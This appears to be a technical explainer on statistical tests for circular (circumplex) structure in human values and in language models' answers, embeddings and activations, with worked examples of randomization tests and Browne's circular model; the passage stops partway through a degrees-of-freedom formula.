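# Do language models arrange human values in a circle? Tests of circumplex structure and what they show

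## The circle of human values and where to look for it in a model

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published the main statement of his theory of basic human values in 1992. The theory names a small number of broad goals that people in all cultures recognise and arranges them in a circle, with compatible goals next to each other and conflicting goals on opposite sides. Psychologists have studied this circle mostly through questionnaires. In the last few years, computer scientists have begun to look for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of human writing. A model with such a circle may organise values somewhat as people do, but the circle may also have a less interesting cause, such as the wording of the questions.

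### Ten values and the reasons for their order

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide people's lives. This makes them more general than attitudes or norms, which concern particular actions and objects. He derives ten values from three universal requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so universalism in the last row is also next to self-direction in the first.

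| Value | What it aims at | Higher-order value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
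| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the protection of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

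The order rests on the claim that acting on one value can serve some values and conflict with others. Someone who chases personal success will often have less time for others who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. The same success tends to raise that person's standing and authority, so achievement goes well with power. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, while tradition and conformity both involve submitting to outside expectations. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of defying authority, which serves self-direction and stimulation but violates conformity. The paper also divides the circle in two other ways. Some values concern outcomes for oneself and others concern outcomes for other people or institutions, and some protect against anxiety while others express growth.

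Among the four higher-order values, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience both conflicts, and that conflicts between individual values, such as power and universalism, are nearly universal.

The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz compares the circle to the colour spectrum, which can be divided into few bands or many. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided it into 19 values. Their circle runs through self-direction of thought and of action; stimulation; hedonism; achievement; power over people and over resources; face, meaning the protection of one's public image; personal and societal security; tradition; conformity to rules and conformity towards other people; humility; benevolence as caring and as dependability; and universalism as concern for everyone,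 as care for nature and as tolerance. Tradition now comes before conformity, whereas the older theory placed it outside conformity, towards the rim. Schwartz and colleagues consider both placements plausible. Some work on language models uses 20 values. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a list that adds objectivity, meaning the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view, between tolerance and self-direction of thought. The result of any test that counts how often data match the predicted order therefore depends on the list and order the researchers chose.

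The circle is also distinct from the ranking of values. Across societies, people tend to rate caring for those close to them high and dominance low. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) separates this ranking from the correlations between values, which show whether someone who gives unusual weight to power also gives unusually little to benevolence. A chatbot that praises kindness and disowns power matches the usual human ranking, but that alone is not evidence of a circle.

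### What counts as a circumplex

Psychologists use the word circumplex for a set of variables whose similarity falls steadily with their distance around a circle. For a long time they mostly judged this by plotting the variables and looking, a method that Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, call the "eyeball test" and find unsystematic. A circumplex in the full sense involves several claims, and data can satisfy some of them and fail others:

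- Two dimensions are the best description of the variables. A line would lose too much, and a third axis would add little.
- The variables keep a circular order. Starting from any one of them, similarity falls on the way to the far side and then rises again. For eight evenly spaced scales, *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture* gives the minimum: neighbours correlate more than scales at right angles, these more than scales 135 degrees apart, and opposites least.
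- The spacing is equal. Ten values would sit 36 degrees apart, and twenty would sit 18 degrees apart.
- The radius is equal, which means that the circle accounts for every variable equally well.
- No rotation is better than another. Schwartz's two opposed pairs would then be handy landmarks, and another pair of perpendicular axes would describe the values just as well.

A strict circumplex places variables around a circle with even spacing and equal radius. A quasi-circumplex keeps the circular pattern but lets spacing and radius vary. Let θᵢ be the angle of variable i. In the strict form, the similarity between variables i and j is f(θᵢ − θⱼ), where the angles are evenly spaced and f falls as the gap widens to 180 degrees. In the quasi-circumplex, the similarity is rᵢrⱼf(θᵢ − θⱼ), where the angles are free and each variable has its own radius r. The documentation of circumplex, a package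 for the statistics language R, presents the two as rival models that one can fit to the same data.

Schwartz's theory requires only something like the looser form. Schwartz and colleagues say in a footnote that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so values drawn opposite each other need not be the pair most in conflict. The theoretical matrix in *Steering Geometry* spaces 20 values exactly 18 degrees apart, so a model could fail to match it and still be consistent with Schwartz's theory.

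### Similarity matrices, correlation, cosine and centring

Every test of a circumplex starts from a similarity matrix, a table with one number for each pair of variables. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* includes a small matrix for six kinds of work interest, measured in 4,545 people. The six interests are in their predicted circular order, with conventional next to realistic.

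| | Realistic | Investigative | Artistic | Social | Enterprising | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | – | 0.38 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Investigative | 0.38 | – | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Artistic | 0.08 | 0.51 | – | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Social | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.45 | – | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Enterprising | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.49 | – | 0.51 |
| Conventional | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.51 | – |

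Along the top row, the correlations fall from 0.38 to −0.03 at the opposite side of the circle, then rise to 0.29. The investigative row departs from this pattern, because its opposite, enterprising, correlates at 0.31, higher than the 0.26 for social, which is one step nearer. Real matrices nearly always have such exceptions, and researchers use statistical tests to judge how many are too many. Opposites in this matrix are unrelated or only weakly related. Acton and Revelle point out that opposite variables need not correlate at −1, and that correlations may run from 0 to 1 when all the variables share a common factor.

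The numbers in this matrix are correlations. A correlation compares two lists, here the same people's scores on two interests. It is 1 if the lists rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they show no such pattern, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. A cosine treats each list as an arrow, or vector, and measures the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The correlation between two lists is their cosine after subtracting each list's average from its scores.

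Centring is a separate step that subtracts each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose one person rates achievement 6 and benevolence 5, with an average of 5.5 over the whole questionnaire, and another rates them 2 and 3, with an average of 2.5. The first person's raw scores are higher on both values, so the two values seem to go together. After centring, the first person has +0.5 for achievement and −0.5 for benevolence, and the second has the reverse. The person who scores higher on one value now scores lower on the other, because centring has removed the first person's habit of giving high ratings. Rozen and colleagues describe this as the recommended practice in research on values.

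The data form a grid with a row for each value and a column for each person. Centring subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column. The same operation works when the columns hold something other than people, which will matter for models. After centring, the entries in each column add up to zero, so the values cannot all resemble each other. If the k rows have equal length, the average cosine between different rows must be −1/(k − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten values. Some negative cosines therefore appear whatever the data contain, and only their arrangement can be evidence of a circle.

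### Three places to look in a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Developers first train the model only to predict the next piece of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use as a chatbot. Researchers can look for value structure at three points.

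The most obvious place to look is the model's answers. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of models, researchers use Schwartz's theory more than any other theory of values, often with his own questionnaires. Rozen and colleagues gave models the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of the 19 values. One describes someone who thinks it is important to take care of people close to them. The respondent rates how similar they are to that person, from 1 to 6. A model can do this as readily as a person can, and the scores go into a correlation matrix as usual. However, questionnaire answers are a narrow sample of what a model does, and according to the review they often differ from the values visible in open-ended conversation.

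A second method uses embeddings, so it needs no answers. An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a piece of text to represent its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of the 57 descriptions. Raw embeddings of questionnaire items rarely give negative similarities, because the sentences share much of their grammar and style even when their meanings clash. They therefore subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings from each one, which centres the grid of items and coordinates.

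The remaining place to look is in the model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes for every piece of text it processes. To find values there, Abootorabi and colleagues assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a given value and one that is neutral about it. In their simplest method, they average the activations for each sort of answer and take the difference between the two averages, which gives a direction for that value. They pick the layer where the two sorts of answer separate most clearly, centre the 20 value directions, and compute the cosine for each pair. They do this for a base model and its instruction-tuned version to test whether the later training changes the geometry. Researchers can also add a direction to the activations as the model runs to push its output towards the value, which is called steering.

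A value direction may depend on whether the model was prompted to express the value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) distinguishes values that a model expresses without being prompted to from values that a prompt tells it to express, and examines what their directions share and how they differ.

### What takes the place of people

The human circle is a pattern of differences between people. If everybody answered a questionnaire identically, there would be no correlations to compute, even if each person felt torn between success and kindness. A language model is a single set of weights, and it will give much the same answers every time if the randomness of its output is set to zero. Researchers therefore have to decide what varies in place of people, and their choices differ considerably.

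Rozen and colleagues varied the instructions, running each style of prompt 300 times per model at two randomness settings. One style gave the plain questionnaire, and the others told the model to answer as a person with a given title and surname, a person with a given age, gender, job and hobby, a character the model had invented earlier, or a person devoted to one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tests 23 closed and 83 open models, each under a range of prompt contexts. Its questions come from the World Values Survey, a general opinion survey, and annotators marked which of Schwartz's ten values each question counts for or against.

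With embeddings, the columns of the grid are the coordinates of the vectors. Pellert and colleagues replace the psychologist's one rating per person with one number per coordinate, and the later steps of the analysis can stay the same. They call this substitution a working hypothesis and do not say that the two kinds of data are equivalent. The cosines between value directions are also computed from coordinates, in this case those of one layer.

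A circle would mean something different in each case. Among 300 personas, it would show how the model expects different sorts of people to answer. Among embeddings, it would show which statements are close in meaning. In activations, it would reflect how the model represents text that expresses a value. Schwartz's explanation, that a person who acts on one value gives up some of another, does not directly apply to any of these cases.

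### Where a human-like circle could come from

The first possible source of the circle to consider is the training data. People who hold values wrote most of the text that models learn from, and they may well mention helping friends alongside justice more often than alongside wealth. A model could pick up the circle from these patterns. The training data could also include descriptions of the circle itself, since the theory and its questionnaires are on the internet. Pellert and colleagues accept that their questionnaire may have been in the training data, but doubt that this matters much, because they told the models nothing about their aim. That addresses the worry about hints in the prompt, but does less to rule out memory, since a model can place familiar sentences near each other without a hint.

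Prompts can also introduce a circle. If researchers tell a model to answer as someone devoted to nature in one run and as someone devoted to rules in the next, they supply the differences between respondents themselves, one value at a time. The answers about the other values are still informative, because the model has to work out how such a person would feel about them. The example texts used to derive value directions raise a similar problem. Many of the arguments that Abootorabi and colleagues use carry several value labels, and an argument labelled with both benevolence and universalism will pull those two directions closer together. For this reason, the team repeated its analysis on a subset that favours arguments with a single label.

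The last candidate is the evaluation itself. Researchers choose the layer, the list of values, the ideal spacing and whether to centre, and any of these choices can change the result. The method of comparing the model with people can change it too. Rozen and colleagues turn each correlation matrix into a flat map on which similar values lie close together, then shift and rotate the model's map to fit the human one and measure the remaining distance. This is legitimate because such a map has no natural top or bottom. But the fitting would bring even randomly scattered points closer to the human circle, so the distance means little unless we know how close random points would come.

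## Testing circular order by shuffling the labels

In 1987 Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie published a test of circular order called the randomization test of hypothesized order relations. It works on any similarity matrix, including matrices of correlations or cosines. The test counts how often pairs that are near each other on the circle are more similar than pairs that are farther apart. It then repeats the count with shuffled labels to find how often a random order does as well. The psychologist Terence Tracey implemented the test in a computer program, RANDALL, in 1997. Many of its users study vocational interests, where psychologists have argued for decades over whether six kinds of interest form a circle, and their arguments apply equally to values.

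### From a matrix to a p-value

The matrix of six work interests above, listed in the order that the psychologist John Holland proposed, can illustrate each step.

1. List the predictions. Six interests form 15 pairs: six pairs of neighbours, six pairs two steps apart and three pairs of opposites. Each pair of neighbours should be more similar than each of the nine pairs that are not neighbours, which makes 54 predictions. Each pair two steps apart should be more similar than each pair of opposites, which makes 18 more, or 72 in all.
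2. Count the predictions that hold. In this matrix 63 hold, eight fail and one is a tie. Five of the failures involve the high correlation between investigative and enterprising.
3. Compute the correspondence index, which is predictions met minus predictions violated, divided by all predictions. Here it is (63 − 8)/72, or 0.76. An index of 1 means that every prediction holds, and 0 is what chance gives on average.
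4. Shuffle the names. The numbers stay where they are, and the six names go onto the rows and columns in a new order. There are 6! = 720 ways to do this, and each gives a new count.
5. Find p, the share of the 720 assignments that meet at least as many predictions as the original one.

For this matrix, only 12 of the 720 assignments reach 63, so p is 12/720, or about 0.017. All 12 describe the same circle, because starting from a different interest or going round in the other direction doesn't change which interests are adjacent. So no matrix of six variables can produce a smaller p, however well it fits.

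*RTHORR*, another R package, includes a current version of the program. For up to eight variables, the code in *R/randall.R* tries every possible assignment of labels. For nine or more, it draws 50,000 assignments at random, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.00002. The p-value depends only on how many predictions are met, whereas the index also counts a tie as less bad than a violation.

An older method treated each prediction as a separate coin toss. According to Tien (2009), in *Cultural Encountering*, it also used only 54 predictions, leaving out the 18 comparisons between neighbours and opposites. The coin-toss method fails because the predictions are not independent. Each pair of neighbours takes part in nine of them, so one odd correlation can break several at once. *The Structural Validity of Holland's R-I-A-S-E-C Model* (du Toit and de Bruin, 2002) reports data from four groups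 of young black South Africans. In one group, 144 men from the Eastern Cape, 53 of the 72 predictions held. A result this good would have a probability below 0.0001 if the predictions were 72 fair coin tosses, but the relabelling test gave p = 0.07.

### How the counts grow

If n variables are equally spaced around a circle and n is even, their circular order gives n²(n − 2)²/8 predictions. The smallest possible p-value is 2n/n!, because the same circular order can be listed from n starting points and in two directions.

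| Variables | Pairs | Predictions | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 72 | 12/720, about 0.017 |
| 8 | 28 | 288 | 16/40,320, about 0.0004 |
| 10 | 45 | 800 | 20/10!, about 0.000006 |
| 20 | 190 | 16,200 | 40/20!, far below anything that random shuffles can measure |

Schwartz's ten values, spaced evenly around a circle, form ten pairs at each of the distances 36, 72, 108 and 144 degrees, and five pairs of opposites. The circular order predicts that each pair will be more closely related than every pair that is farther apart. Each pair at 36 degrees is compared with 35 farther pairs, each at 72 degrees with 25, each at 108 degrees with 15, and each at 144 degrees with 5, which gives 350 + 250 + 150 + 50 = 800 predictions.

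The count changes if tradition and conformity share one wedge of the circle, as they did in Schwartz's older theory. The circle then has nine wedges, 40 degrees apart. Tradition and conformity are at distance zero from each other, and 11 pairs lie at each of the four other distances. This gives 770 predictions if the researcher expects these two values to be the most similar pair, or 726 if the researcher predicts nothing about that pair. The smallest possible p for the 770 is 4/10!, because only four assignments now describe the same arrangement: the original, its mirror image around the shared wedge, and each of these with tradition and conformity swapped. RTHORR accepts a custom list of distances, so either version is easy to run. But two studies of ten values may have used different predictions, which would make their indices not quite comparable.

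With few variables, p is also a poor measure of how well the data fit a circle. *Validation of the ICA-R interest inventory* tested two interest questionnaires on 317 Croatian students. The indices were 0.86 and 0.51, yet p was 0.02 for both, which is the lowest possible value for six interests after rounding. A group can even meet more predictions than another and have a higher p. Among du Toit and de Bruin's men, the Eastern Cape group met 53 predictions with p = 0.07, while the North West Province group met only 48 with p = 0.03. This can happen because each matrix is compared only with its own shuffles, and some matrices give high counts under many different orders. Du Toit and de Bruin judged the fit poor in all four groups, including the two with p below 0.05, because the indices were below 0.5 and the benchmark for American samples is about 0.70.

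*Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture* is at the other extreme. Its eight scales met 283 of 288 predictions, for an index of 0.97 and p below 0.0005, which is about as good as the test allows. But the high index is less surprising because Locke, who built the scales, chose the items for their positions around a circle and ran the test on the same respondents whose answers had guided that choice.

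### A pattern that passes without being a circle

A small p rules out the explanation that the labels are unrelated to the similarities, but it does not show that the variables form a circle. Suppose eight variables, numbered 1 to 8 in their predicted order around the circle, actually form four pairs: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8. Similarity is high within each pair and has the same lower value for any two variables from different pairs. The pairs have no order, because each is equally far from all the others.

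The four similar pairs are all neighbours on the predicted circle, and each is more similar than any of the 20 pairs that are not neighbours, so 80 predictions hold. The other 208 predictions compare equal numbers and are ties. No prediction is violated, so the index is 80/288, or 0.28. Eight variables can be paired in 105 ways, and only two of these put every variable with a neighbour on the circle: the original pairing, and the one that joins 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7 and 8 with 1. No other pairing reaches 80, so p is 2/105, or about 0.02. The matrix passes by the usual standard of 0.05, although it has no order around the circle beyond the pairing of neighbours.

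Real data contain few exact ties. A little noise would turn roughly half of the 208 ties into predictions met and half into violations, which leaves the index near 0.28 on average. Adding variables lowers both the index and p. With six variables in three such pairs, the index is 0.38 and p is 2/15, or 0.13. With ten variables in five pairs, the index is 0.22 and p is 2/945, or 0.002. The longer lists of values that researchers now use therefore make it easier for a pattern with no circle in it to pass. This is a reason to look at the index before the p-value, though there is no accepted cut-off for a good index.

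A second pattern is closer to Schwartz's theory and harder to tell from a circle. Suppose the eight variables are two values from each of the four higher-order values, arranged as two crossed axes. Similarity is high within a group, moderate between groups at right angles and low between opposed groups. Then 192 predictions hold and 96 are ties, so the index is 0.67 and p is 2/315, or about 0.006. The four groups are in the predicted order, but nothing distinguishes the two values within a group, so the data contain two oppositions and no gradual change from one value to the next. This pattern could therefore produce an index close to the American benchmark for interests.

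### Circles against clusters

Gati (1982), in *Testing models for the structure of vocational interests*, argued that doing better than chance is too weak a test, and reanalyzed 13 published data sets with a stricter method. The circle did better than chance in 11 of them but passed the stricter test in only two. His alternative model groups the six interests into three pairs: realistic with investigative, artistic with social, and enterprising with conventional. It passed the stricter test in six of ten data sets.

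Whether clusters beat the circle has depended partly on how researchers state the predictions. *The structure of vocational interests* (1991) found an advantage for the clusters in 18 data sets. *Evaluating Holland's and Gati's Vocational-Interest Models* (1993) replied that this comparison had used an incomplete set of the circle's predictions, and concluded that the circle was superior across 104 published matrices. *Cross-Cultural Structural Equivalence of RIASEC Models and Measures* (1996) then applied the relabelling test to samples from 18 countries. The clusters fitted the international samples as well as they fitted the American benchmark, but the circle did not fit equally well across cultures. *An examination of the structure of roe′s eight interest fields* (Tracey and Rounds, 1994) compared five models of a different set of eight interests and found that one circle model and one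 cluster model described the data best.

The obvious remedy is to score the same matrix against the rival pattern, but comparing the two overall scores can mislead. Tien compared a circle with three clusters using data on the interests of 366 male students in Taiwan. Of the circle's 72 predictions, 61 held, for an index of 0.69. Of the clusters' 36 predictions, 34 held, for an index of 0.89. Tien concluded that the clusters fit better, but the two indices score different lists of predictions. The clusters predict only that the three pairs inside clusters will be the most similar, and 27 of those 36 predictions also follow from the circle. The useful evidence is in the predictions that only one of the models makes. Of the 45 that only the circle makes, 35 hold in Tien's correlations. About half would hold if the students' interests formed three clusters and nothing more. Of the nine that only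 the clusters make, eight hold.

Both models therefore capture some real structure. Six of the circle's 11 failures involve investigative and artistic interests, which are neighbours on Holland's circle but correlate at −0.38 here. Tien points out that Taiwanese students had to choose between natural sciences and humanities early in high school. A circle with a wide gap between science and art describes these students better than either an evenly spaced circle or three separate clusters.

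Other methods can also distinguish between the models. *The structure of vocational interests in Germany* (Nagy, Trautwein and Lüdtke, 2010) applied the relabelling test to the circle and to two cluster models, and the test supported all three. Confirmatory factor analysis, which fits a statistical model to the correlations themselves, supported only the circle. *An examination of gender imbalance in Scottish adolescents’ vocational interests* says that researchers have not settled on one method over the other, and it reports results from both.

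### Shuffling only some of the names

The ordinary test breaks up the clusters as well as the order, so a matrix with strong clusters scores well against its own shuffles. A restricted shuffle keeps one part of the pattern fixed and tests the rest. *Restricted permutations; using the permute package* (Simpson, 2026) documents software for restricted shuffles, and RTHORR already uses the same package for its ordinary shuffles.

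In the four-pairs example, if we keep each pair together and shuffle the pairs around the circle, every arrangement meets exactly 80 predictions, so p is 1 and the apparent evidence for a circle disappears. In the example with two crossed axes, if we keep the groups in place and swap names only within them, the number of predictions met stays the same. Again p is 1, which correctly shows that the data have no finer order than the four groups.

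For Schwartz's ten values, with hedonism counted under openness to change, the groups contain three, two, three and two values. The value names can be shuffled within groups in 3! × 2! × 3! × 2! = 144 ways, so a perfect match to the predicted order would give p = 1/144, or about 0.007, which makes this a usable test. Shuffling whole groups is much less useful because there are only three different ways to place four groups around a circle, so p can never be below 1/3. The claim that openness opposes conservation while self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence needs other evidence, such as how large the differences in similarity are, or whether they recur in independent data sets.

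### Correlating similarity with distance

A related method keeps more of the information in the numbers. Nathan Mantel introduced it in 1967 to detect clusters of disease, and statisticians also know it as a form of quadratic assignment. It compares a matrix of observed similarities with a matrix of predicted distances. The researcher calculates the correlation between the two across all pairs, which is strongly negative if the circle is right. The researcher then repeatedly shuffles the labels on one matrix, recalculates the correlation each time, and finds the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as negative as the original.

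The second matrix can represent any hypothesis. Schnell and colleagues (1985) applied such comparisons to sunbird songs, dominance among sparrows and the order in which baboons walk. For the baboons, the hypothesis was that animals of the same sex stay close together. A researcher studying values could correlate the similarities with a matrix of clusters as well as a matrix of distances around the circle.

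The shuffling is essential because the pairs are not independent. Twenty values form 190 pairs, but each value belongs to 19 of them, so poor data for one value distort 19 numbers at once. An ordinary p-value for a correlation assumes 190 independent observations, but the evidence comes from only 20 values. With six variables, a perfect match gives a correlation of −1 over 15 pairs and an ordinary p-value of zero, even though one in 60 of the possible label assignments fits just as well.

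The error can also be very large with 20 values. Suppose the values form a perfect circle, but in an order unrelated to the predicted one, and the closeness of two values is the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0.3 between observed and predicted closeness has an ordinary p-value of about 0.00001. By a normal approximation, roughly one random order in 200 reaches 0.3, which is several hundred times as often as that p-value implies.

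*Value Faces* (2026) reports a result of this type for the values people demonstrate in conversations. The correlation between two values falls from 0.26 for neighbours to −0.17 for opposites, and the rank correlation between similarity and distance is −0.54, with p below 0.001. That p-value is reliable only if it was calculated by shuffling the names of the values. The size of the rank correlation is also weaker evidence than it may seem, since the four unordered pairs described earlier give an ordinary correlation of −0.51. The steady fall in average correlation with distance is better evidence, because with unordered pairs the average would drop once after the neighbours and then stay flat.

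*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* applies this test inside language models too, comparing how well the models' value axes fit Schwartz's circle before and after shuffling the labels.

### Reading a failure

A matrix can fail the relabelling test for reasons other than the lack of a circle. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three language models rated 1,636 Chinese occupations on Holland's six interests. The correspondence index was 0.65, not far below the American benchmark, but p was 0.136. On average the correlations were in the right order: 0.09 for neighbours, −0.08 for interests two steps apart and −0.33 for opposites. Six names can be arranged in only 60 different circles, so a p of 0.136 means that about eight of them fitted at least as well as Holland's.

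Han and colleagues attribute the result to a weakened gradient. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the test uses only the order of the similarities. Shrinking every difference by the same factor would change neither the index nor p, so some pairs must be out of the order the circle predicts. Random disagreement between the models is also an unlikely cause, since their agreement on each interest ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The ratings may have a different structure, or they may form a rough version of Holland's circle that six names are too few to confirm.

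Noise is a better explanation when the sample is small. With the 144 men from the Eastern Cape, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.08. In this group, realistic interests correlated more with conventional interests (0.110) than with enterprising ones (0.093), as predicted. Another sample of 144 men could easily have reversed that order, and enough reversals of this kind will make a real circle fail the test.

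The variables may also form a circle in another order. Du Toit and de Bruin drew maps of their data and found that social and artistic interests had swapped places among the women in both provinces. For the Eastern Cape women, 52 predictions hold under Holland's order, and 57 hold with those two labels swapped. But the swap was chosen after looking at the data, and one of the 60 possible circles will always fit best, so a claim of a new order has to be tested on new data.

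Finally, the values may be in the right order but unevenly spaced. The test compares pairs from different parts of the circle, so it assumes that neighbouring values are about the same distance apart everywhere. If three consecutive values span 40 degrees and the next gap is 110 degrees, the first and third values are closer together than the two neighbours separated by the gap, even though they are two steps apart. The test counts this as a violation, although Schwartz's theory allows such gaps. A method that estimates each value's angle from the data can distinguish uneven spacing from a wrong order.

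## Testing by fitting a circle to the data

In 1992 the statistician Michael Browne published a model that estimates where each variable lies on a circle and measures how well the circle accounts for all the correlations together. Psychologists call it the circular process model. The relabelling test uses only the order of the similarities, while Browne's model also uses their sizes. Browne and Stephen du Toit wrote a program called CIRCUM to fit the model. The R package CircE, documented in RDocumentation's *CircE.BFGS*, gives results that match CIRCUM's, and the newer package circumplex fits the same model.

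### What the model estimates

Suppose two variables, i and j, are separated by an angle d. According to the model, their correlation is

ζᵢζⱼ(b₀ + b₁ cos d + b₂ cos 2d + b₃ cos 3d + …)

This is the quasi-circumplex formula from earlier, written in full. Each variable has its own communality index, ζ (zeta), which replaces the radius. Its square is the share of that variable's variance that the circle explains. The b weights are the same for all variables, cannot be negative and add up to 1, so the sum in brackets is 1 when d is zero. The first weight, b₀, is a level of similarity that all pairs share, and b₁ controls how far similarity falls between neighbours and opposites. The cosine terms are called harmonics, and those after the first adjust the shape of the fall, for example by making it steep at first and then flat.

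The program estimates the angles, the communality indices and the weights together. Only the differences between angles matter, so the researcher fixes one variable at its theoretical position and the program places the others relative to it. The researcher can impose equal spacing by fixing all the angles at their theoretical positions, and equal communality by making all the variables share one communality index, ζ. CircE has a separate switch for each restriction, and both are off by default.

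The documentation for circumplex includes a worked example with data from 1,166 undergraduates who answered a questionnaire about problems in dealing with other people. The questionnaire has eight scales, which should lie 45 degrees apart around the circle.

| Scale | Theoretical angle | Estimated angle | Communality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusive | 45 | 11 | 1.00 |
| Domineering | 90 | 90 (fixed) | 0.77 |
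| Vindictive | 135 | 125 | 0.93 |
| Cold | 180 | 170 | 0.78 |
| Socially avoidant | 225 | 195 | 0.86 |
| Nonassertive | 270 | 251 | 0.96 |
| Exploitable | 315 | 269 | 0.94 |
| Overly nurturant | 360 | 294 | 0.81 |

The scales keep their predicted order, but the gaps between them range from 19 degrees (nonassertive to exploitable) to 79 degrees (intrusive to domineering). The index of 1.00 for intrusive is a warning sign because it would mean that the circle explains everything about that scale, including the random error found in every short questionnaire.

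The estimated weights are 0.450, 0.440, 0.074 and 0.036. For exact opposites the three cosines are −1, 1 and −1, so the sum in brackets is 0.450 − 0.440 + 0.074 − 0.036 = 0.048. This is the lowest value anywhere on the circle, which CircE reports as the minimum common score correlation. The model therefore predicts no negative correlation for any pair of scales, even though the scales form a recognisable circle. b₀ is probably large because students who report many problems of one kind tend to report many of the others too. Similarly, a language model could give power and universalism a positive cosine and still arrange its values in a circle, as long as values closer together on the circle have higher cosines.

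### How good is the fit?

The program searches for the estimates that bring the predicted matrix as close as possible to the observed one. The remaining gap, called the discrepancy, is zero for a perfect match. Multiplying the discrepancy by the sample size minus one gives a chi-square statistic. If the model were exactly true, chi-square would be about equal to the degrees of freedom, which are the number of correlations minus the number of freely estimated quantities.

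In the example, chi-square is 81.2 with 10 degrees of freedom, so a strict test rejects the model (p < 0.0001). But nobody expects questionnaire scales to form an exact circle, and with 1,166 people the test can detect very small departures from one. Researchers therefore rely mostly on fit indices, which measure how large the misfit is. Two of them appear in most studies:

- RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is the square root of (χ² − df)/(df × (N − 1)), where df is the degrees of freedom and N the sample size. It is zero if χ² is below df. Here it is the square root of 71.2/11,650, or 0.078. Lower is better.
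- CFI, the comparative fit index, compares the model with one in which no variables correlate at all. Chi-square exceeds the degrees of freedom by 71 for the circle and by about 4,500 for the model without correlations, so CFI is 1 − 71/4,500, or 0.984. Higher is better.

Fitting the stricter versions to the same students shows which part of the ideal circle fails.

| Model | Angles | Communality | df | RMSEA | CFI |
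|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-circumplex | Free | Free | 10 | 0.078 | 0.984 |
| Equal communality | Free | Shared | 17 | 0.100 | 0.956 |
| Strict circumplex | Equally spaced | Shared | 24 | 0.185 | 0.790 |

Requiring equal communality worsens the fit somewhat, and requiring equal spacing as well worsens it much more. Acton and Revelle (2002), in *Interpersonal Personality Measures Show Circumplex Structure Based on New Psychometric Criteria*, found a similar pattern when they fitted Browne's model to seven samples of people who had answered questionnaires about how people deal with each other, all designed to form circles. With both constraints, RMSEA ran from 0.092 to 0.163. Letting the spacing vary while keeping communality equal lowered it in all seven samples, to between 0.067 and 0.111. Unequal spacing in a language model's values would therefore not be a sign that the model differs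 from people.

How good the fit must be is less clear. Acton and Revelle cite a suggestion by Browne and Robert Cudeck that an RMSEA below 0.08 is reasonable, though Browne and Cudeck said such thresholds were a matter of judgement. Strus, Łakuta and Cieciuch (2021), in *Anankastia or Psychoticism?*, accept anything below 0.13, arguing that RMSEA seems to come out too high for circumplex models. In the strict form, their own circle of eight broad personality traits had an RMSEA of 0.089 in one sample and 0.097 in another, which meets their threshold but not the 0.08 one.

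The two indices also conflict quite often. In *An examination of gender imbalance in Scottish adolescents’ vocational interests*, CFI was between 0.91 and 0.96, above the usual minimum of 0.90, but RMSEA was high, between 0.11 and 0.14. *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations*, a study of life goals, reports a CFI of 0.937 and an RMSEA of 0.104, and suggests that the high RMSEA could be due to a small sample. That explanation seems doubtful because the 90% confidence interval, which allows for sampling error, starts at 0.091. CFI is easier to satisfy when the variables correlate strongly, because it compares the tested model with one that assumes no correlations. That model then fits so badly that almost any other looks good by comparison. Readers therefore need studies to report both indices.

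### When a good fit means little

With p variables there are p(p − 1)/2 correlations. The unrestricted model estimates p − 1 angles, p communality indices and m free weights, where m is the number of harmonics. (There are m + 1 weights, but they must add up to 1.) The degrees of freedom are therefore

p(p − 1)/2 − (p − 1) − p − m

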